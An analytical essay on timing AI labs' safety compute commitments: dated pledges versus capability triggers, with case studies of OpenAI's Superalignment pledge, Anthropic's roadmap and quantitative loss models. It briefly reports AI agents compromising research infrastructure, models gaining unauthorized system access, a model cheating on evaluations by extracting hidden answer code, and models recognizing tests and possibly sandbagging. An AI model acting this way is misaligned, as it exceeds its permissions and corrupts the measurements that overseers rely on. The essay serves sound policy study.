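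One commenter replied to Dickens that a constant 5 percent might be enough, because the safety workforce becomes more capable as the problem gets harder. The commenter agreed that more resources would keep improving the odds, and thought that pausing capability work for a few years once AI reached roughly human level would help enormously, though a pause seemed unlikely.

Companies might change their priorities once their systems are nearly dangerous, but Dickens would find this easier to believe if they were already putting safety first. His objection applies to any plan that leaves the increase for later, whether in one step or several. A laboratory that adopted a constant 15 percent today would be easier to believe, because outsiders could check the share immediately.

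## What has become of dated promises of safety effort?

AI companies have attached dates to safety work a few times, which provides a short record for checking Dickens's doubts. OpenAI's 2023 promise is the most similar to the laboratory's 5 percent plan, because it named both a share and an end date.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It also aimed to solve the core technical challenges within those four years, so the compute and the research had the same deadline, July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

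OpenAI's promise included a share, a base and an end date, but not how much compute the company had secured or when in the four years the team would get it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the work, nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

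The base of a compute promise matters as much as its schedule. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as its compute grew. If that compute grew threefold a year until mid-2025 and 2.5-fold a year after that, roughly in line with Epoch AI's figures, the promised amount would have been 6.7 percent of the total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.9 percent after three.

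Kahn's six sources all said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below that share. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, leadership routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into its four-year effort, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

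Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever never came back to work, and the sources thought he was the only member with enough influence to win the argument over compute. With quarterly budgets, keeping a four-year promise depends on sixteen separate budget decisions.

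Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources also described one team's budget, whereas OpenAI had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

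In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the commitment, and asked for the actual percentage only if it did not (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so it could answer without giving a figure. In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company.

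In little more than a year, the promise's purpose had widened from controlling superintelligence to safety in general, which made it easier to keep. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound much larger than it was. Outsiders can't check either version because no figure has been published.

On its original terms, the promise doesn't fall due until July 2027, and OpenAI could still keep it with a small share of its compute. Suppose the company had delivered nothing by July 2026 and its compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year. It could make up the full amount with about 2.2 percent of the next year's compute if the promise meant 20 percent in each year, or 0.5 percent if it meant 5 percent in each. These figures would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed. Even so, a company that used roughly 4 percent of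 its compute for safety, as Anthropic seems to, could probably keep this promise without raising that share.

Late delivery would satisfy the wording of the promise but defeat much of its purpose, because a team that gets its compute in the fourth year can't use it for experiments that should have shaped the first three years.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic has set dates for pieces of safety work instead of a share. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap as a detailed list of non-binding goals. Anthropic introduced the list in February 2026, in the same revision of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause. The company explains in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of the goals need several departments to work together, and that it hopes public goals will force them to.

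The table shows the goals that Anthropic's *Previous goals* records as finished, changed or retired by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as done on 2 April |
| Plan and cost a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
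| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

Six of the seven were due by 19 October. Anthropic counts five of them as done, including the one it postponed by four and a half months. That is a much better record than that of the 20 percent pledge, but these promises are also easier to keep. Most are promises to produce a report, a prototype or a set of proposals, which a company can do without taking much compute from anything else.

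Anthropic announced the postponement ten days before the goal was due. It wanted the same people to speed up a broader program of security improvements, due in July 2027, which it thought would do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. If Anthropic had treated the original date as binding, it would have had to finish the project it considered less useful first.

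The retired goal is more troubling because it was the only one about alignment. Anthropic ran regular alignment assessments and kept an up-to-date version of Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. But it tested its own arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it stopped a planned routine check of training data, which had found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic withdrew the goal eighteen days after the target date, while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

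The Roadmap's alignment section therefore had no dated goal in October 2026. In the same document, Anthropic says AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic may have good reasons to rethink the goal, but it is doing so only a few months before the earliest date in that forecast.

The search for jailbreaks had the clearest test. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outside testers it pays to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human testers had weeks to months. In February, Anthropic had defined success as matching or exceeding what its outside testers found, so readers can at least compare the result with the promise. But the company chose the goals and judged the results itself, and part of the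 Roadmap is secret.

Five goals remain, with dates from 15 December 2026 to 1 July 2027. None sets a safety share. The most relevant is to publish a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, though Anthropic can also meet that goal by explaining why it decided not to publish one.

### OpenAI's dates for capability

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set dates for automating its own research. It aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reported. Altman said the company might "totally fail" but thought the public should know its plans, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

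OpenAI declared that it had met the first target on schedule, by its own measurements. The second target has become less demanding, at least in its wording, because the company now describes a researcher that works under human supervision. The company hopes that an automated researcher will also do safety research, but neither target commits it to assigning any share of the new labor to safety.

Instead, OpenAI promises to slow or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it admits that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with capability. Its safety effort therefore depends on what it discovers, while its capability research has a public deadline. The company has published detailed figures on its researchers' use of AI agents, but no comparable figures on how much of the 20 percent it delivered.

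### Effort that moved after incidents

The largest shifts toward safety in 2026 were unscheduled. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release.

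Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in the remaining reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. This is the closest thing in the company's account to a sudden rise in the share going to safety. But it applied to only one kind of experiment on one class of model, and total reinforcement-learning compute had fallen sharply.

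OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It let other workloads resume as each met new security standards, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing AI means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Axios also lists OpenAI's head of safety systems among several recent departures, so the people who set those standards may not be there to apply them.

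Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in the institute's own tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning. OODA Loop reports that some of these environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring after most training had resumed.

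Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria rather than serve until a set date.

However, Fortune (2026) reports that this move started in April, three months before the disclosures, so it may not have been a reaction to the summer's incidents. In early May, Anthropic postponed its Roadmap project to speed up other security work, so a security drive was probably already under way. Only the training pauses clearly came after the incidents.

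These companies moved effort within days or weeks, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team waited ten months for compute it never received. After an incident, managers have a specific fault to fix and a reason to stop arguing about priorities. But a company can learn this way only from incidents it survives, and the effort goes toward the fault that the incident exposed. The new work was largely monitoring, isolation and access controls, which are valuable but don't replace research that takes a year.

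### How much so few cases can establish

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the only one to give safety research a stated share of compute over a stated period. If someone initially considered every rate of keeping such promises, from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely, and then counted OpenAI's pledge as broken, their 95 percent range for the rate would still run from about 1 to 84 percent. Counting the pledge as broken is itself an assumption, because it doesn't fall due until July 2027.

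Anthropic's results count for less than the same number of independent cases would, because one company set and graded all the goals over eight months. The record is also incomplete, because a pause after a hacking incident makes the news, but a laboratory that raised its safety share on a planned date might never tell anyone. There is no comparison group either, so nobody knows how much compute the Superalignment team would have received without the pledge.

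One failure can still show how a promise fails, though it is weak evidence of how often promises fail. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's pledge had no schedule, no published amount and no protection from quarterly budgeting. A laboratory can fix all three problems in its own plan without waiting for more cases.

### Proposed minimum shares

Proposals for regulation specify a share of compute more clearly than a date. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research whose results they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum, so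 the increase has no fixed date.

When the group models the effects, however, it assumes that the 25 percent minimum, together with a 70 percent minimum for outside customers, begins when companies reach Automated Coder. A company planning for this rule would still need a forecast of that milestone.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. They gave no date for reaching that share. They also asked for less than the AI Futures Project does, even though a third is the larger fraction, because their share applies only to research and development. In Gan's starting laboratory, safety and capability research together use 55 percent of all compute. If compute stands in for the budget, a third of that is about 18 percent of all compute. The AI Futures Project's two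 minimums would give safety at least 25 percent of all compute, which is 83 percent of the compute left for research after serving customers.

### When public authorities set the date

Governments have more experience with dated duties, but they postpone them too. The European Union's AI Act originally required providers of many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to meet its main safety duties from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

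The law took effect in the last week of July 2026, days before the first deadline. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late, not because the systems had become less dangerous. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties begin a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. The final law kept only the dates. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 bore the cost of preparing early, while those that had delayed got another 16 months.

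Cryptographers face a forecasting problem more like the laboratory's. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's communication, but nobody knows when one will exist. In May 2022, the White House set a goal of removing as much of this risk as feasible by 2035. The National Security Agency later required most new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from January 2027. In November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed discouraging the weaker versions of today's public-key methods after 2030 and forbidding all of them after 2035.

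The usual argument for starting early comes from Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Here y corresponds to the laboratory's preparation time and z to the wait for the dangerous capability. The extra term, x, is needed because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists, so an organization has to finish the replacement x years before the machine arrives.

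Like the laboratory, the organization has only a forecast for z. In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break a common form of encryption by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. Suppose an organization needed eight years to change its systems and had records that must stay secret for ten. It should have started by 2008 to keep its risk to one in seven, or by 2013 if it accepted an even chance of being late. Both dates had passed when Mosca made the estimate, so a better forecast would not have changed what the organization should do next.

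The estimated size of the quantum computer required has since fallen. In 2019, researchers calculated that breaking the same form of encryption would take about 20 million imperfect quantum bits. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced this to under a million, though the computation would take up to a week instead of eight hours. He supported the proposed dates of 2030 and 2035 even though he didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because he didn't want security to depend on slow progress. In March 2026, Google set itself an earlier deadline of 2029 for moving to quantum-resistant methods.

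## When does a date work better than a capability trigger?

Gidney supported fixed dates for replacing encryption, but an AI laboratory can test its own models and use a capability trigger instead. Either policy can leave the laboratory too little time to prepare.

### Forecast error and warning time

Let W be the warning time in months between the rise in the safety share and the arrival of the dangerous capability. If the laboratory needs P months to prepare, the rise comes W − P months too early when W is greater than P, and P − W months too late when W is less than P. W is uncertain for different reasons under a date than under a trigger.

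If the share rises on a date s, the warning time is T − s, which is as uncertain as the forecast for T. If it rises on a trigger, the warning time is

W = g − d + e.

Here g is the time between the models reaching the trigger level and the danger arriving, d is the time the laboratory takes to measure that level and act on it, and e is the measurement error in months, positive when the reading is too high. The formula doesn't include the arrival forecast, so the forecast could be wrong by ten years without affecting the trigger, as long as the leaders are right about g.

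If preparation takes P months, a trigger that fires less than P months before the danger is too late, even if the measurement is perfect. The table gives the expected loss, measured in equivalent months of being too early, for the usual example. In that example, preparation takes 12 months, a month too late is nine times as bad as a month too early, and warning times are normally distributed.

| Average warning time | No error | Standard deviation 3 months | Standard deviation 6 months |
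|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| 15 months | 3.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| 12 months | 0 | 12.0 | 23.9 |
| 9 months | 27.0 | 29.5 | 38.9 |
| 6 months | 54.0 | 54.3 | 59.0 |

The best date loses 15.8 early months when the forecast's standard deviation is 9 months, and 31.6 when it is 18 months. A trigger with an average warning of 15 months does better than either date, even with the larger error. A perfectly accurate trigger with 9 months' warning does worse than the date based on the narrower forecast.

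If the leaders can choose any trigger level, they can allow for error by choosing a lower one. The best trigger then loses 1.755 early months for each month of standard deviation in its warning time, and the best date loses the same amount for each month of standard deviation in the forecast. The trigger is therefore better whenever its warning time is less uncertain than the arrival date. But there may be no measurable sign early enough. If the capability depends on an unexpected discovery, g could be zero, and a laboratory that starts only on arrival loses 108 early months.

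Faster progress also shortens the warning. Suppose the leaders place the trigger three doublings of METR's time horizon before the danger, expecting each doubling to take four months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If progress sped up that much, the 12 months of warning would shrink to 6.3. The trigger would fire earlier than planned, but if the laboratory needed all 12 months to prepare, it would still be almost six months late.

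### How well laboratories can measure capability

The time horizon is an obvious basis for a trigger because forecasters already use it to predict Automated Coder. But METR warned in a May 2026 notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) lists for that set take people eight hours or longer, so the set contains little that a very capable model would fail.

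METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. According to a secondhand report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week. A laboratory that chose a 40-hour horizon as its trigger in May would have waited more than six months for a reliable reading from METR, and the models might have passed the trigger in the meantime.

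Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new tests include work that requires judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI models. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trigger based only on tasks that a computer can check could therefore fire well before AI can choose its own research directions.

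Scoring can matter even more than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
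|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The usual method gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and the other two gave 71 and 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A 40-hour trigger would have fired under the other two methods but not under the usual one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap from 11.3 to 71 hours is 10.6 months of progress, and the gap from 11.3 to 270 hours is more than 18 months.

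The confidence intervals give a rough idea of a trigger's timing error. With the usual scoring, the range from 5 to 40 hours is three doublings, or 12 months, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 months. A trigger would then be about three times as precise as a date based on the narrower forecast. With the cheating attempts left out, the range from 13 to 11,400 hours is almost ten doublings, or 39 months. The standard deviation is then about 10 months, and the trigger would be slightly less precise than the date. These estimates include only measurement error. Uncertainty about how far the danger lies beyond the trigger level would make both triggers less precise.

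METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far beyond existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, but such a judgment is hard to write into a trigger in advance. A laboratory can at least decide beforehand how to score cheating.

Some errors come from the human completion times that METR uses to measure the models. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in those times might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. If horizons double every four months, a 30 percent reduction equals about two months of progress, and a 60 percent reduction equals more than five.

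A trigger also has to specify the kind of task. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. If both horizons doubled every four months, visual computer use would reach a given number of hours about two years after software.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model deliberately underperforms, the trigger fires late or not at all. Repeating the test wouldn't correct this, because the results would be too low each time.

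Even a good measurement takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, may publish much later, and doesn't promise to test every model. A laboratory can run its own tests sooner, including on models it hasn't released, but outsiders then have to trust its results.

### The case for conditional plans

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with a proposal based on capability or risk thresholds. The government would identify automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for it. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute from that research to safety, defenses against AI-related harm, or wider use of existing AI.

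The main argument for capability triggers is that people can agree on them even if they disagree about how far AI research can be automated and how much this would speed up progress. Those who expect little acceleration can accept a strict rule above a high threshold because they don't expect it ever to apply, while those who expect a lot get a plan before it is needed. Setting a date would require both groups to resolve their disagreement about when the danger will come.

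A conditional plan also uses fewer resources if the danger never comes. The Institute wants policies that need few resources or are useful even if automated research proves harmless, and that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A laboratory that raises its safety share on a set date does the extra work either way. This matters most when the danger is distant and its timing is very uncertain. If the mean arrival is ten years away with a standard deviation of five years, the best date in the usual example loses 105 early months, almost as much as waiting for the capability to arrive.

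The proposal leaves the hardest part to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, which would develop the thresholds and say how companies should divide resources between capability and safety. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources, but the move wouldn't be automatic. Fist, Khan and colleagues also acknowledge in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

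The Institute's illustrative thresholds would give very different amounts of warning. One is a fast enough rate of improvement on tests that models haven't yet mastered, which could come well before any harm. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major form of encryption. The dangerous capability would already exist by then, so a laboratory that needs 12 months to prepare would be ready 12 months late. A threshold based on the harm from incidents would also be met too late. The Institute expects that automated research could speed up progress with limited warning, which is a reason to choose early signs over dramatic ones.

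### The case for dates

A laboratory can follow a date without measuring capability. Managers can count back from it to decide when to hire reviewers, build tests and reserve compute. If the laboratory publishes how it classifies its compute, outsiders can check on the day whether the share devoted to safety has risen, without understanding the models or seeing confidential test results.

One advantage of a date is that nobody can postpone it by disputing a test. A 2026 dispute over a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy suggests how much this matters. The threshold is meant to give early warning of AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2 but described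 it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR's Ajeya Cotra said in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

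METR's review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it concerned, following an 11-week investigation with unusual access to the company's data. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a trigger set at a doubling of the pace might or might not have fired. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A dispute over whether the trigger had fired could use up a third of a 12-month preparation time, even if everyone acted in good faith.

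There are also serious arguments that popular measures overstate capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real research than on METR's tests. If he is right, a trigger based on those tests would fire too early. But a laboratory that didn't want to raise its safety share could make the same argument whether or not it was true.

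A trigger may never fire if the dispute over it is endless. Take the trigger with an average warning of 15 months and a standard deviation of 3. When it works, the loss is equivalent to 5.5 early months. If it never fires, the laboratory starts on arrival and the loss is 108. With the narrower forecast, the best date is therefore better than the trigger if the trigger has more than about a 10 percent chance of failing. With the wider forecast, that threshold is about 25 percent. If leaders consider a month late 99 times as bad as a month early and choose the trigger level for that ratio, they should prefer the date under the narrower forecast once the trigger's chance of failing exceeds about 1.4 percent.

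A date therefore works best when the danger is fairly close, the forecast is reasonably narrow and people have reasons to contest the test.

### When the date keeps receding

These advantages depend on keeping the date. If leaders can revise it, they can delay the work by disputing the forecast, just as they could under a capability trigger by disputing the test. With the narrower forecast, the best date is 12.5 months away. If every new forecast puts the danger equally far ahead, the best date will always be 12.5 months away and the laboratory will never start, as in the earlier case of a constant hazard.

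Even a forecast that recedes more slowly can cause a long delay. If the mean moves half a month later for each month that passes, the laboratory starts in month 25. If it moves nine-tenths of a month later, the laboratory starts in month 125. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in less than a year, so the event looked further away at the end of that period than at the start.

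Postponing a date is sometimes right, because a newer forecast usually contains more information and a laboratory that ignored good evidence of slow progress would waste effort. But leaders can choose which forecast to believe. A company that switched from Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for Automated Coder to Lifland's could postpone its date by two years without any new evidence. The record of past promises suggests that the safety promises most likely to survive are those whose dates nobody has an interest in moving.

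### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A laboratory also has to decide which outcome to keep certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe with rules that fix the division of compute. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research depends on the compute it gets and the models it uses, but not on how well safety research works. With a fixed division of compute, each level of capability therefore arrives on the same date whether safety research succeeds or fails, and the uncertainty about safety research affects only the risk.

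Under a risk ceiling, by contrast, the laboratory slows down whenever the hazard would exceed the limit, so weak safety research causes a longer delay. Gan sets the ceiling so that, in his main case, staying under it uses 12 months of the laboratory's lead over a rival. If safety research is half as productive, staying under the same ceiling uses 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. A laboratory that can delay for only a year would then have to break one of its promises.

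Fixed shares of compute can follow the calendar, but they don't guarantee safety. One of Gan's rules gives 25 percent of compute to safety research and cuts capability research to 7.7 percent. Under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model.

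Gan compares this choice to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of prices and quantities. A regulator can set a price on pollution and let the amount vary, or set the amount and let the cost vary. In Weitzman's analysis, the better choice depends on which error becomes more harmful as it grows. By the same reasoning, a lab should fix its dates if a small extra delay would let a reckless rival overtake it, and fix the level of risk if a small increase in it would be worse.

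A capability trigger is closer to a fixed share than to a risk ceiling. It responds when models improve faster than expected, but not when safety research goes badly. Only a risk-based trigger responds to both, and it needs the most difficult measurement, because an assessor has to know the hazard itself. Even a fixed share is difficult to enforce, since the assessor has to classify compute for research that serves both safety and capability. Gan acknowledges that his model idealizes the measurement of hazard. He also treats the pace of capability progress as known, so his fixed shares remove only the uncertainty about arrival dates that comes from safety research.

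*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a rule that changes with both time and evidence. In the model, a firm expands a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and it can't reverse the expansion. The firm learns about the danger by expanding and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gains than society does.

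The regulator forbids the firm to expand the technology faster than she would herself, given what she knows. She updates this limit as evidence arrives and doesn't tax the firm below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better for her in the worst case, whatever extra information the firm has and however its interests differ from society's within the model. If the firm goes slower, it does so to keep the option of stopping after bad news, and this caution also helps the regulator.

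They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would still want to follow at every later point, so it doesn't depend on her ability to commit herself. A fixed date does require commitment, because leaders who learn that the danger is further away will want to postpone the date.

The model supports giving an outside body the power to revise the limit, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can safely revise its own date. In the model, the person who updates the limit acts in society's interest, whereas a laboratory that sets its own limit is in the position of the firm. The model also limits the scale of the technology and doesn't determine how large the safety share should be. In an extension, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but the speed at which this happens doesn't depend on how much anyone spends on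 safety.

### Combining a date with a trigger

Leaders can raise the share on a set date, or earlier if a trigger fires. The share then still rises if the trigger fails, and it can rise sooner if progress is faster than forecast.

Suppose the trigger gives an average of 15 months' warning, with a standard deviation of 3, but has a one-in-five chance of never firing. Relying on the trigger alone loses 26.0 early months on average, compared with 15.8 for the best date alone under the narrower forecast. Using both, with the date set near month 20, reduces the expected loss to 10.8. The date can be about seven months later than it would be without a trigger, because the laboratory relies on the date mainly when the trigger fails. When the trigger does work, the combined rule loses 8.2 early months, compared with 5.5 for the trigger alone, because the date sometimes comes first and leads to some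 unnecessary early effort.

Combining a date with a trigger also helps if the trigger always fires but fires too late. Used alone, an accurate trigger with nine months' warning loses 27 early months. Adding a date in month 17 cuts the loss to 12.8, because the laboratory has often started before the trigger fires and is never more than three months late.

Another rule sets a minimum share of compute for safety from a fixed date and raises it further when a trigger fires. For example, a laboratory could raise its safety share from 5 to 15 percent of all compute on the date, and to 25 percent when the trigger fires. On Gan's learning curve, the first increase provides 59 percent of the extra learning that the full increase to 25 percent would. If the compute comes from customers, they lose 46 percent as much service as they would under the full increase.

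The minimum share reduces the harm from a late trigger. Suppose a laboratory needs the extra learning from 12 months at 25 percent to be prepared. After a year at 15 percent, it would need only about five more months at 25 percent, so a trigger with six months' warning would be early enough. However, the laboratory has to maintain the extra 10 points until the danger arrives, however long that takes, and it still needs a working trigger for the rest of the increase.

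To stop the date from receding, leaders can allow revisions only at scheduled reviews, such as every January and July. This prevents them from postponing the date whenever they are short of compute or see a convenient forecast, and outsiders know when to ask for an explanation. However, it also delays the response to new evidence. If forecasts move sharply earlier, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did in April 2026, a laboratory that must wait six months to respond could lose half of a 12-month preparation time, a loss equivalent to up to 54 early months.

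The laboratory can avoid most of that drawback by letting new evidence move the date earlier at any time and requiring a scheduled review only for postponements. It shouldn't necessarily forbid postponements. If a laboratory had followed Kokotajlo's median for AGI since April 2025 but could only move its date earlier, its date would have stayed at mid-2027, a year before the one implied by his April 2026 forecast.

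Even with scheduled reviews, a laboratory could postpone the date by six months every six months. The plan therefore needs a limit on the total postponement, perhaps 12 months from the original date. If the danger turns out to be much further away, the laboratory will have started too early and will lose an early month for each unnecessary month of safety effort. An outside body could approve a longer postponement, but the laboratory would have to give it the forecast, the test results and the reasons for the change.
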